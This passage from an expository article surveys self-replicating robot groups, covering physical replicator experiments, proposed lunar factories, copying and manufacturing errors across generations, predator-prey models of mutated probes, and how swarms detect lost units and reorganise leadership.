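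Neither formula accounts for how neatly the parts are laid out. Chirikjian quantifies this with entropy, a measure of disorder. If a part is equally likely to be in any of W arrangements, its entropy is log₂ W bits. A cube that is equally likely to arrive in any of 24 orientations has an entropy of about 4.6 bits, while one that always arrives in the same orientation has zero. Symmetrical parts are easier to assemble because more of their orientations are equivalent.

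### What people have built

Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams built robots that could assemble copies of themselves from cubes (*Self-reproducing machines*, 2005). Cornell University's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), mentions two earlier physical replicators. One assembled Lego parts while moving along tracks, and the other consisted of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when someone shoved them.

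The cubes built by Zykov and colleagues were each about 10 cm wide and contained a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication. Each cube's two halves could swivel against each other, so a stack could bend. To replicate, a stack of four bent over and put its top cube on the table. The remaining three then picked up new cubes from feeding stations and added them to the cube on the table. A robot could not reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy also had to move to complete the assembly. Replication took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

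The robots did only the assembly. The experimenters supplied the cubes, and the table supplied power through contacts in its surface. Sensors detected when a new cube was attached, which is a much simpler check than testing whether a finished robot works. By Chirikjian's simple ratio, the robot's degree of self-replication is four, below his rough range of tens or hundreds for existing replicators.

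A RepRap 3D printer can print many of the mechanical parts for another printer, but a person has to assemble them. One design contains about 3.1 kg of printed plastic and 1.6 kg of motors, electronics and other parts that it cannot print. Its closure by mass is therefore about 65%, although the plastic filament for the printed parts also comes from outside.

Xenobots are clusters of living frog cells. In experiments that Kriegman and colleagues published in 2021, xenobots swimming in a dish pushed loose frog cells into piles, and some of the piles developed into new swimming clusters. The experimenters supplied complete living cells, so the xenobots only had to gather them. The process stopped after a few generations at most.

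*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow by adding parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Each part is a motorised bar with a magnet at each end, 28 cm long when contracted and 43 cm when extended. In the main demonstration, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

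The same robot could replace a dead part. Each bar is programmed to contract and let go of its neighbours when its battery is nearly empty. When the experimenters triggered this response, the walking stick fell off and rolled down the slope. The robot had already attached itself to a spare bar, and within about six minutes it was walking with the replacement.

These experiments came closest to replication when a finished tetrahedral robot helped make a second one from ready-made bars. The robot stood over a slot in a raised platform, reached down and lifted six flat, connected bars by one joint so that they could close into a tetrahedron. After the last change to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

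A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. To test the bars without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random movements. The flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44% of runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that it would have formed with more time. Even if that is true, a group losing robots would need a much more dependable method.

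### Lunar factories on paper

In the summer of 1980, participants in a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara planned a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The summary in NASA's *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes a remotely controlled factory that people could reprogram to make many products, including more factories.

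The initial "seed" would have a mass of 100 tons. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) lists among its contents 12 tons of paving robots, 4.4 tons of mining robots and 4 tons of mobile robots for assembly and repair. The seed would also have warehouses and a central computer system.

The 2016 paper recommends avoiding full closure at first, because making computer chips would take heavy equipment and much of the factory's resources. It also suggests that each generation could build a more advanced one instead of an exact copy. The paper predicts that, after another couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots will make chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people make them on Earth.

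A factory with nearly full closure may still need large deliveries. Freitas and Merkle's book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites studies that concluded 90–96% of a factory's mass could come from lunar sources. It also describes workshops between 1978 and 1980 that produced preliminary estimates for partially self-replicating factories of 15 to 107 tons, which could double in number every 90 days.

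Suppose a 100-ton factory on the Moon and all its descendants each build a copy every three months, importing 5% of each copy's mass from Earth. The first copy needs five tons of imports. The tenth doubling adds 512 factories and needs 2,560 tons within three months. Growth would probably slow long before then because deliveries could not keep up, even if the Moon still had plenty of ore.

Ellery's designs aim for higher closure by using a few materials for many purposes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* still adds material from asteroids to achieve full physical closure. Ellery's earlier paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) examines whether the Moon could supply the materials, but it sets aside the problem of protecting machines from dust, which a working group of machines could not ignore.

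Such factories remain proposals, and *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) warns that they may not be feasible for a long time. Their estimated doubling times are therefore design goals, not measured replication rates.

### More builders or more workers

Designers also have to decide how many robots in a group should be able to build others. *Modeling Self-Replicating Robotic Systems*, a software project, extends an earlier simulation that compared six arrangements for missions such as building a habitat in space.

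The simulated robots collect raw material, print parts and assemble new robots. A worker can only collect raw material. Building one takes two time steps and uses two units of printed parts and one unit of parts that the group cannot make. Adding a printer to a robot requires the same parts and time again, and so does adding assembly equipment. A replicator has both, so it requires three times as many parts as a worker and takes three times as long to build.

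The group starts with 300 units of the parts it cannot make, enough for 300 workers or 100 replicators. It also has 100 units of printed parts and 50 of raw material, with another 500 of raw material to collect nearby. A robot has a 1% chance of being lost in each step it spends collecting, or more if it is poorly built. Printing and assembly equipment each have a 0.1% chance of breaking per step of use. These risks are a tenth as large for the original factory-built machines.

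The earlier simulation gave the following average numbers of robots over 100 runs:

| Arrangement | After 30 steps | After 50 steps | After 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replicator builds only workers | 13 | 19 | 28 |
| One printer and one assembler build only workers | 14 | 20 | 29 |
| Replicators build only replicators | 16 | 39 | 84 |
| Replicators build replicators and workers | 23 | 66 | 142 |
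| Printers and assemblers build more of both | 41 | 129 | 137 |
| Printers and assemblers build more of both, and workers | 44 | 164 | 166 |

Groups with a fixed number of builders grew slowly because extra workers did not speed up assembly. When every robot had the full equipment, each copy took longer to make and used more of the scarce parts. The fastest-growing groups built separate printers and assemblers, but by step 50 they had nearly run out of scarce parts, so they almost stopped growing.

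The ranking changes when the group has more time. In the later software project, which also allows repairs, the single replicator built all 300 workers but took about 1,600 steps. The replicators that built only other replicators used up their scarce parts in about 130 steps and ended with an average of 67 robots. The project's reliability estimates are not credible, since its mean times between failures range from almost zero to 44 trillion steps.

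Equipment failures can remove the advantage of having many builders. When the risk of assembly equipment breaking rose to 15% per step in the earlier simulation, groups with one builder or one pair averaged 17 to 18 robots after 70 steps, while the others averaged between 9 and 17. But the results varied widely between runs, and factory-built equipment had a lower risk of breaking, which favours a central builder.

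The simulation also leaves out breakdowns unrelated to a robot's task, such as those caused by a freezing night. These breakdowns make it riskier to rely on a central builder, because replacements stop when it fails. A builder that makes one robot a year can sustain about ten workers if their annual loss rate is 0.10. If the builder has the same loss rate, it has only a 37% chance of lasting ten years.

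A single surviving replicator could restore a whole colony, given enough time and resources, as the 2017 paper argues. But at the earlier rates of b = 0.12 and d = 0.10, its line would have an 83% chance of dying out.

### Swapping modules

Where people can deliver spare parts, a group can replace broken modules instead of building whole robots. *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots* (Shi, 2021) proposes this for nuclear disposal sites, where robots become contaminated and repairing them is dangerous for people. Each robot would consist of replaceable modules for movement, power, computing, communication, handling objects and protection against radiation. Robots would diagnose faults and replace modules in themselves or in one another.

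Sharing spares makes the same stock go further. Suppose two robots each have a battery that fails once a year on average, and each robot keeps one spare. A robot's battery supply lasts the year if it has no more than one failure, which has a probability of

e^(−1) × (1 + 1) = 0.74

The chance that both last the year is 0.74², or 54%. If they share the two spares, they can handle any two failures between them. With an average of two failures a year, the chance is

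e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2) = 0.68

Sharing therefore raises the chance from 54% to 68% with no additional batteries.

Shi compared robots that could take spares from one another with robots that could use only their own. The comparison used a score that combines reliability and hardware cost, with higher scores being better:

| Working time | Shared spares | Own spares only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
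| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1,800 | 0.17 | 0 |

The times are in arbitrary units. Sharing made little difference at first because few robots had used up their own spares, but it helped more as the mission went on. Both scores eventually fell towards zero because the stock was limited.

These are calculations, not tests with physical robots, and they ignore the time needed to swap a module. Sharing also depends on how reliably one robot can repair another. For one fixed set of modules, Shi's score was 0.47 when robots repaired each other as reliably as they repaired themselves, and 0.39 when repairs by another robot never worked. At least one robot must also be able to reach a broken one and handle its modules, so a fault that disabled every robot's arm would end the swapping even if plenty of spares were left.

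Shi does not compare swapping modules with replication, but a rough calculation shows that replication can require much more delivered mass for a small group. Suppose a 100-ton lunar factory can make 95% of the mass of each one-ton robot. It saves 0.95 tons of deliveries per robot, so it has to build about 105 robots to save its own mass. A group of six that loses 0.6 robots a year would need about 175 years to go through that many replacements. For most of that time, delivering whole robots would require less total mass than delivering the factory and the parts it cannot make, and delivering only the failed modules would require even less. Replication starts to make sense for a much larger group, or for one that deliveries cannot reach.

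## Copying errors and variation between generations

A robot delivered from Earth comes from the original factory, but one built by another robot can inherit its builder's faults and pass them to every machine descended from it. If faults build up until copies can no longer replicate, the lineage has suffered an error catastrophe.

A machine can make a mistake when it copies the stored instructions, or it can have perfect instructions and still make a part incorrectly, for example by cutting a shaft slightly too short. These two kinds of fault need different remedies, but they have sometimes been confused in the debate about self-replicating probes.

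### Errors in the instructions

Biologists have studied copying errors in self-replicating molecules. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) defines the error threshold as the longest set of instructions that a replicator can sustain at a given error rate.

A simple version shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the instructions have L symbols, the machine miscopies each one with probability p, and any error stops the new machine from replicating. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − p)^L. If each unit makes R copies in its lifetime, the lineage can last only if

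R × (1 − p)^L > 1

For small p, L must therefore be below about ln(R)/p. At the 1.2 copies per lifetime used in the earlier examples, a group with a million symbols of instructions could tolerate at most one error in about 5.5 million symbols.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports copying errors in a 1,791-byte program. The program trains a small language model to recite the program itself, and the recited text becomes the next generation's program. Over three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. None of the altered copies worked. In one, the error changed the name under which the program saved its trained model, so the model could not be found.

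About 72% of the copies were good, which corresponds to roughly one error in 5,400 bytes. A lineage with 20 offspring per generation easily survives that error rate, but one with 1.2 copies per lifetime would not, because each parent would leave an average of only 0.86 good copies (1.2 × 0.72), less than the one needed to replace it.

Harmless errors can persist. When Hintze added comments, which the program never executes, to a model, a misspelling in one comment passed to all 20 of the model's children, and then to all 20 children of one of them. Some kinds of instructions also tolerate errors better than others. In the cube machines that Lano designed, one wrong symbol should have little effect, but an added or missing symbol would do serious damage.

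Early life may have needed error correction to copy long instructions reliably, but needed long instructions to encode error correction. According to *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025), high mutation rates limit a molecule to about 100 units, and the instructions for every known error-correcting enzyme are much longer. Engineers can avoid this problem by building error correction into the first machine. For example, a machine could store three copies of its instructions and use the majority symbol at each position. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a given position, at least two are wrong there only about three times in a trillion. The machine can also check a new copy of the instructions and replace a bad one before it builds anything.

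### Kowald's model of declining probes

Checking the instructions does not prevent manufacturing errors, such as a badly cut shaft. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that such errors could explain why no alien probes have been found in the solar system. Self-replicating probes could otherwise fill the galaxy within a few million years, so their absence is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations.

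Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so they also make parts for the next generation of ribosomes. In models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough. Below a critical threshold of accuracy, each generation makes more errors than the last until protein production collapses. Living cells normally stay above this threshold.

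Kowald modelled probes on the unsafe side. The function of a probe in generation n, as a fraction of the original's, is

S(n) = q^n

where q is the fraction of function that each generation passes on. The time a probe takes to replicate is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the level at which replication becomes impossible and k sets the overall speed. As S(n) approaches S_d, the replication time grows without limit.

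In the main example, each generation loses 5% of its function (q = 0.95), replication stops at 10% (S_d = 0.1), and k is 425, so the first generation takes 500 years to replicate. The formulas then give:

| Generation | Remaining function | Time to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 years |
| 10 | 60% | 850 years |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 years |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 years |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 years |
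| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 years |

By generation 45, function has dropped below 10% and replication stops. The stars are five light years apart, so the probes never get beyond 225 light years. Travelling at 1% of the speed of light, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. Without errors, they would have reached 225 light years in 45,000 years.

Kowald calls this a toy model, and its limit depends heavily on the loss per generation. If each generation lost 1% instead of 5%, the probes would last 229 generations and travel about 1,150 light years. To cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in steps of five light years, they could lose only about 0.01% per generation.

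The slowdown can cause a group to shrink long before replication stops. Suppose the first generation has a replication rate of 0.12 per year, the loss rate is 0.10, and later generations slow down as in the table. By the fifth generation, the replication rate is about 0.095, too low to replace the losses.

### Why designers might accept such a probe

Kowald grants that a probe could avoid error catastrophe, since living cells do. He argues that nobody would want to pay for one:

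1. Anyone who builds probes has a limited lifespan. The longest-lived animals reach 100 to 200 years, and people who no longer aged might average 1,000. A few thousand years is a generous upper guess for any intelligent species.
2. People prefer results they will live to see. Even without errors, probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away.
3. Distant stars are less valuable. They pose less of a military threat, and each additional star system adds fewer discoveries.
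4. Resources are limited, so designers will favour a probe that replicates quickly over one that can replicate forever.
5. Accuracy takes time. A stricter machine rejects more parts, and it has to build more inspection equipment for each copy. The fastest design will therefore be too inaccurate to avoid error catastrophe.

The first four premises are reasonable for a project lasting tens of thousands of years. The fifth has the least support. Kowald points out that very inaccurate machines also replicate slowly, because their poorly made equipment works badly. The fastest design therefore has intermediate accuracy, but his curve of replication time against accuracy has no numbers, so that design could be on the safe side of the threshold. To answer the Fermi paradox, the argument also has to hold for every civilisation that builds probes.

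Designers of machines that work closer to Earth might well accept a limited number of generations. Chirikjian would consider it a great success if machines in space multiplied the initial effort by a factor of 10 to 100 before they stopped replicating. Seven doublings would multiply a group by 128, and if each generation kept 95% of the previous one's function (q = 0.95), the seventh would still have 70% of the original function.

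Suppose, however, that a group has to last, and that it keeps a steady size by copying randomly chosen members to replace those it loses. With a loss rate of 0.10 per year, the average generation of its members rises by one every ten years, so it would reach generation 45 in about 450 years at that rate. The designers of such a group would have good reason to devote resources to accurate copying.

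### Which replies reach the problem

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, defends self-replicating probes against Carl Sagan and William Newman's earlier worry that mutated probes could multiply like a cancer. Wiley points out that computers copy enormous amounts of data with almost no uncorrected errors. A probe could be designed not to start if its instructions failed a checksum, which is a short number calculated from a file. The number almost always changes if the file does.

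Wiley also estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) reject this comparison because a single probe would probably contain many cell-like components as well as complex software. But they agree that the risk of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

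None of this addresses the errors Kowald describes, which occur "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. Every checksum would pass while the probes got steadily worse. Wiley comes closer with another suggestion, that a highly intelligent probe could inspect its offspring and recognise any that were severely abnormal. However, the parent probe may not register a 5% loss of function as severe, especially if its own instruments have deteriorated.

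*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, by Ellery, replies to Kowald directly. Ellery proposes several layers of error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations, and argues that protecting the instructions this way also rules out error catastrophe. This misses Kowald's point for the same reason. Ellery then suggests that precise measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality over the generations. This does address Kowald's point, but Ellery doesn't estimate the resources it would require, which are the basis of Kowald's argument.

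### Calibration and symmetry

Calibration against a fixed reference can stop errors from accumulating because each generation does not rely on the accuracy of the one before. Suppose a machine makes a 100 mm measuring bar by matching its parent's bar, with a typical random error of 0.01 mm. The errors sometimes add and sometimes cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 0.1 mm after 100 generations. If every generation instead checks its bar against the fixed reference, the typical error stays at 0.01 mm.

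Partial calibration also works. The general rule is

new error = a × inherited error + fresh error

where a is the share of the inherited error that remains after calibration. If a is 1, the typical error keeps growing. If a is below 1, it levels off at the typical fresh error divided by √(1 − a²). Removing only half of the inherited error in each generation would hold the total at about 0.012 mm. The stable and unstable outcomes for ribosomes differ in much the same way.

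The standard has to be something the machines don't copy. One candidate is the wavelength of light given off by a particular kind of atom, which is the same on the Moon as on Earth. But the instrument that measures the wavelength is itself manufactured, and its faults could pass to later generations. Accurate length measurements would also miss other defects, such as impure metal or a hidden crack.

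Chirikjian proposes using symmetry to check for copying errors without an outside standard. If a machine uses a mould to make a casting, then uses the casting to make the next mould, random flaws accumulate. In a symmetrical part, these flaws appear as differences between areas that should match. For example, a machine could compare the six spokes of a wheel and give each one the average shape. If the errors in the spokes were independent, this would cut the typical random error to about 41% of its previous size.

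A symmetry check cannot detect an error that affects every side equally. If each casting came out 1% smaller than the last, the wheel would stay symmetrical but lose more than a third of its diameter in 45 generations, and only comparison with an outside standard would reveal the shrinkage.

Parts that lose symmetry are also harder to assemble. A perfect cube fits its hole in 24 orientations. If a flaw leaves only one that fits, a machine that inserts the cube at random succeeds once in 24 tries. Chirikjian suggests simple ways to reduce the disorder of loose parts, such as pushing them into a bowl. A machine with worn sensors could still do this. In a round tray, halving the distance that the centre of a round part can move from the middle cuts the area available to it to a quarter, which lowers the part's entropy by two bits.

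Chirikjian nevertheless expects manufacturing errors to reduce function over the generations in almost every case, whatever error correction the machines use. This supports Kowald's starting point, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. No physical replicator has run long enough to provide a realistic value of q.

A group could also test its new units and scrap the bad ones, but this lowers its replication rate. With a replication rate of 0.12 and a loss rate of 0.10, a group that scraps more than one new unit in six will shrink.

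### The danger of perfect copies

If a group eliminated every copying error, all its units would share the same weaknesses. As in the beta-factor model, adding more identical units would not help, but adding a second design could. For example, a design might have a seal that fails in unusual cold, with a 1% chance each year of conditions that trigger the flaw everywhere. If half the units had a different design with an unrelated flaw and the same yearly risk, the chance of losing both halves in the same year would be 0.01%.

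Perfect copying also prevents adaptation. Hintze notes that natural selection usually lowers mutation rates because most mutations that have an effect are harmful. The rate never reaches zero in organisms, but it is zero when a language model copies its own file exactly, so the model's descendants cannot evolve however much their surroundings change.

Uniformity also has advantages. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, a review of research on robots that evolve while they work, finds that robots with nearly identical genomes behave alike and that cooperation among them is easy to achieve. Identical robots can also share spare parts, whereas a group with several designs could share fewer.

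Random copying errors are a poor source of useful variety, because every mutation in Hintze's original program was fatal. Engineers could instead start a group with several tested designs and copy each one as accurately as possible.

### Robots with mutable genomes

In *Robots as models of evolving systems*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2022) studied variation in a group of 50 wheeled robots. The robots moved over a light board 4.16 metres square, where red, green and blue light represented three resources. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a computer dimmed the light around each one as it consumed resources. The light slowly recovered after the robot moved away.

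Each robot had a genome of six bytes, two for each colour. In each byte, one bit determined whether the gene was active, and the other seven set how strongly the robot responded to that colour. Robots drove towards brighter light in the colours they responded to. A robot that could not escape a depleted area "died" and lost its genes. Two living robots could then revive it by each giving it half a genome. Genes mutated faster where the light of their colour was dimmer.

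The team tried a range of basic mutation rates in three environments:

- Under constant white light, one range of mutation rates brought the group close to extinction.
- When a circle of light changed regularly from red to green to blue, the harmful range was wider.
- When patches of light changed at random, the range was wider still, and the robots survived best with no mutation at all.

Wang and colleagues measured diversity with the same entropy formula that Chirikjian uses for parts, applied to the seven possible combinations of active colour genes. The score is zero if every robot has the same combination and about 1.95 if all seven are equally common. Groups that ended with lower diversity also had lower survival. Diversity fell over time in the random environment but had almost no net change in the other two environments.

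The link between low diversity and the deaths may not be causal, because mutation in a harsh environment could have reduced both diversity and survival. The robots in the random environment did best without mutation, when their initial diversity did not change. This result supports preserving several existing designs more than it supports copying errors.

The experiment also leaves out manufacturing errors, because the robots revived intact hardware instead of building new hardware. Physics Today's *Evolving robots could optimize chemotherapy* (2022) explains that the team designed the robots to model cancer cells adapting to chemotherapy. Some of the rules therefore differ from those for a machine that has to dig up ore.

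### Would altered probes prey on the others?

In 2005, Chyba and Hand suggested that some probes might mutate into predators that take apart other probes for materials. This could save energy, since the other probes have already gathered and processed the materials needed to build a new one.

Wiley replied that predators could not catch probes spreading outwards at full speed. Predators also have to stop to replicate, and one that appears on one side of the expanding region cannot overtake probes on the other. It could still block the way to the stars behind it, and enough predators on all sides could enclose the original probes. Nicholson and Forgan find the reply convincing for probes on the frontier but note that those left behind in explored regions would be exposed. On the Moon, all the units might work within a few kilometres of one another, so none would have much of a head start.

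Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated a network of 500 stars using the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey. At a single star, ignoring travel, the equations are

dR/dt = b_R × R × (1 − R/K) − d_R × R × P

dP/dt = b_P × P × R − d_P × P

R is the number of prey and P the number of predators, both in thousands, and K is the number of prey that the star's resources can support. The other constants set how fast each population grows and shrinks. Predators multiply only by consuming prey, so they decline when prey are scarce.

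With Forgan's values, the populations at one star swung up and down before settling at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. The star has room for 20,000 prey, so the predators kept the prey 95% below that limit without wiping them out. Across the network, the populations either settled or kept oscillating, depending on how much conditions differed between stars. Forgan concluded that too many probes would remain for predation to explain why nobody has seen any.

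Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one assumption and got a very different result. They reasoned that designers would program probes to recognise one another, so a predator would appear only if a mutation broke that recognition. Such a probe could still mine asteroids, so it would not depend on prey. With x original probes and y predators, their equations are

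dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay is the predators' growth from raw materials, and B is the rate at which original probes mutate into predators. Original probes increase only while the number of predators, y, is below (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 in the model's unspecified units with the example values. Predators grow at a rate of A − γ, or 0.75, even without prey, so their number passes that level and stays above it. After even a single mutation, the original probes die out, but the total number of probes grows almost as fast as if no mutation had occurred.

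Ellery writes in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that predator-prey models produce oscillations instead of extinction. In the model by Chen and colleagues, that is true only in the sense that probes of some kind survive. The group can still renew itself, but every remaining probe descends from a mutant and may no longer do the original task.

These models assume that a working predator appears and do not estimate how likely that is. If most errors make machines worse, as Kowald and Chirikjian expect, a mutation that creates a predator would be rare, but a large group has many chances to produce one.

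Chen and colleagues advise against programming probes to shut down if they mutate too far to recognise the originals, at least for anyone who wants the probes to keep spreading. This safeguard would link recognition to the ability to gather resources, making it more likely that one mutation will damage both. That could produce predators that can feed only on original probes. In the paper's model, the number of probes then stops growing exponentially and either cycles or settles at a fixed level.

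## Coordination after units are lost

A group with many working units can still stop functioning if it loses the unit that gave instructions or if the remaining units cannot agree on what to do next. How much losing one unit disrupts the rest depends on how the group makes decisions.

### A fixed leader or no leader

In a group with a fixed leader, the leader collects reports from the other units, makes a plan and sends out instructions. It can reassign the work of a lost unit, but if the leader itself is lost, the others have nothing to direct them, even if they are undamaged. *A Flexible and Resilient Formation Approach based on Hierarchical Reorganization* (Li and Dong, 2024) points out that a formation with predetermined leaders can fail even if a leader only loses its connection. The formation in that paper could reassign roles and change which units followed which, and it kept flying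 stably after one leader failed.

A leaderless group can lose any single unit without losing its source of instructions, because every unit follows the same rules and reacts to what is near it. However, nobody directly controls what the group does. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* that designers write rules for individual robots and then often need long trial and error to get the behaviour they want from the whole swarm. Leaderless swarms can also take a long time to finish a task or settle on a decision.

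A recent leaderless design is PhySwarm, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*. It treats the swarm somewhat like a fluid. At each place, the density of robots doing a particular job changes for three reasons:

change in density = directed movement + spreading out from crowded areas + switching between jobs

Each robot runs a neural network that uses local observations to set the strength of the three effects. The training rewards success at the task and penalises behaviour that departs from the equations.

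Jin and colleagues made robots fail partway through three simulated tasks. In the first, the swarm carried food to a nest, and it kept doing so more slowly after the failures. In the second, robots in a circular formation squeezed through a corridor and formed the circle again. The circle became more distorted when more robots failed, but the survivors then closed the gaps. In the third, some of the robots relayed messages between a base and a rescue target. The failures reduced the network's connectivity but did not split it into separate pieces.

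Real e-puck robots also performed the three tasks, but the failure tests took place in simulation. Jin and colleagues warn that their density estimates become less reliable when a swarm is small, sparse or fragmented, as it would be after heavy losses. They tested identical robots on flat ground and say that longer deployments still need testing. The equations keep the total number of robots constant, so a version for a self-replicating group would need terms for robots that fail and robots that the group builds.

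### A hierarchy that rebuilds itself

In the self-organising nervous system that Zhu and colleagues developed, the robots form a tree with a leader, or "brain", at the top, and any robot can take over that role. Reports travel up the tree and instructions travel down, and each robot communicates only with the robots directly above and below it. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) explains that each robot also positions itself relative to the one above. A break in the middle of the tree therefore leaves the robots below without a reference point or instructions.

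Every robot starts as the brain of its own one-robot system and carries a map of the tree it should build. When two systems meet, their brains can compare the sizes of the two systems, and the brain of the smaller system joins the larger one. If the systems are the same size, the choice is random. A brain divides its map among the robots directly below it, and each of them recruits robots to fill its part of the map.

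The same procedure repairs the tree after a loss. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and continues with the same target structure and mission. If a robot in the middle fails, each robot directly below it becomes the brain of a smaller system, keeps its own branch, and can join another system later. News of a new brain moves down the tree one link at a time, so a robot that has changed systems ignores invitations from its old system for a while to let the news reach its whole branch.

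Zhu and colleagues tested this with eight real robots, two of them drones. The ground robots navigated using the drones' cameras. In each of five trials, randomly chosen robots failed permanently and nobody replaced them. When ground robots failed, the others stayed together and finished the mission. When a drone failed, some of the ground robots below it lost contact, but the rest continued. In one trial both drones failed and the mission stopped, although some ground robots still worked, because a replacement leader is useful only if it has the equipment the job requires.

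To measure recovery, the team calculated a position error:

E = average over all robots of |actual distance from the brain − intended distance from the brain|

The error jumps whenever the brain orders a new formation, however good the coordination, because the robots need time to move. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared E with a lower bound B, the error that would remain if every robot went straight to its new place at top speed. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from its new place and can travel at 0.1 metres per second. After ten seconds its lower bound is 1 metre. If its actual error is 1.3 metres, the extra 0.3 metres comes from things like detours, collisions and reorganisation.

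The larger tests used 65 simulated robots, each with either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing, and ran 50 trials at each probability. With a two-thirds chance of failure, about 22 robots survived on average, and the brain could be among those that failed. In every trial, the robots that were still working and mobile reorganised themselves, and the position error returned to a low level.

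In some trials at the higher failure level, the group still could not finish its mission because dead ground robots trapped working ones. The position error doesn't measure mission success, since robots can hold a good formation without completing their task.

When Zhu and colleagues cut off all of the swarm's vision or all of its communication for up to 30 seconds, the tree formed again every time and left behind at most three of the 65 robots. They did not let robots search for lost ones in any of the failure tests, and searching would probably have saved more. In a separate mission with real robots, a rescue party found missing robots and brought them back.

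Size is a more serious limit for a group that replicates. In simulations without failures, swarms of up to 125 robots always formed the tree within the time allowed. About 5% of trials ran out of time with 126 to 219 robots, and about 20% did with 220 to 250. A growing group might have to split into several trees.

### Silent units and dead ones

Before a group can replace a lost unit, it has to detect the loss. A unit may be silent because it is dead, but also because its radio is broken, a ridge is blocking its signal, or it has switched itself off to save power. The group also can't tell a late message from one that will never arrive. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the unit is dead, but silence never proves it.

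Many detection methods therefore use a timeout. If a robot does not answer within a set time, the others treat it as out of action. Suppose each unit sends a signal every 10 seconds and one signal in ten gets lost at random. The group has to choose how many missed signals in a row count as a death:

| Missed signals | Time to notice a real loss | Average time between false alarms for one unit |
|---|---|---|
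| 1 | about 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 3 | about 30 seconds | 3 hours |
| 6 | about 1 minute | 4 months |

Six is an easy choice only if signals are lost independently, as the example assumes. Real interruptions often last a long time. A solar-powered robot that shuts down for the lunar night is silent for about 354 hours, so a group with a shorter timeout would count it as dead every month.

If the timeout is too short, the group reassigns a healthy unit's work, or picks a second leader while the first is still issuing instructions. A self-replicating group may also build a replacement it doesn't need. In the earlier example, where the group has 60 processors and each robot needs two, each unneeded replacement would use up a thirtieth of the stock.

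If the timeout is too long, the dead unit's job goes undone and its followers stand idle. If leaders ran for 20 hours on average before failing, like the better field robots in Carlson's thesis, and the other units waited an hour before choosing a new one, the group would have no leader about 5% of the time.

A group can use different timeouts for different responses to a silent unit. Sending messages by another route is easy to undo, so the group can do it after a few seconds of silence. Building a robot uses a lot of resources and may take months, so waiting another week before starting adds relatively little delay.

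Timeouts work badly for faults that come and go. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* proposes that each robot set up a backup path to the leader before any fault occurs. The robot compares the position data it receives over the two paths. If the data differ too much in a statistical test, the robot uses the backup path until the fault clears. The method chooses backup paths with few links and little congestion. In tests with formations of 20 robots, it prevented intermittent faults from disrupting the formation, under the assumption that the leader itself had no faults.

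### Decisions by quorum

A group can protect itself against rival leaders by requiring a quorum, a minimum number of units that must agree before the group acts. If a group of nine requires five votes, any two sets of five voters must share at least one unit, because two separate sets would need ten units. As long as no unit votes for two conflicting plans, the group can never approve both.

If a communication failure splits the nine units into groups of five and four, the group of five can still make decisions, but the group of four has to wait. If the failure splits them into three groups of three, no group can make decisions.

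A quorum can also paralyse a group that has lost many units. If a rockfall destroys five of the nine, the remaining four may work perfectly, but they will never collect five votes. They cannot distinguish this disaster from the communication failure, because in both cases five other units have gone silent.

Lowering the quorum to three would let the four survivors act again. But if the other five units are alive on the far side of a ridge, both groups can make decisions, and those decisions may conflict. For example, both might plan to use the same stock of processors. Each might also replace the units it has counted as lost. The group of four would then build five units and the group of five would build four, making 18 in total when contact returned, twice the intended number.

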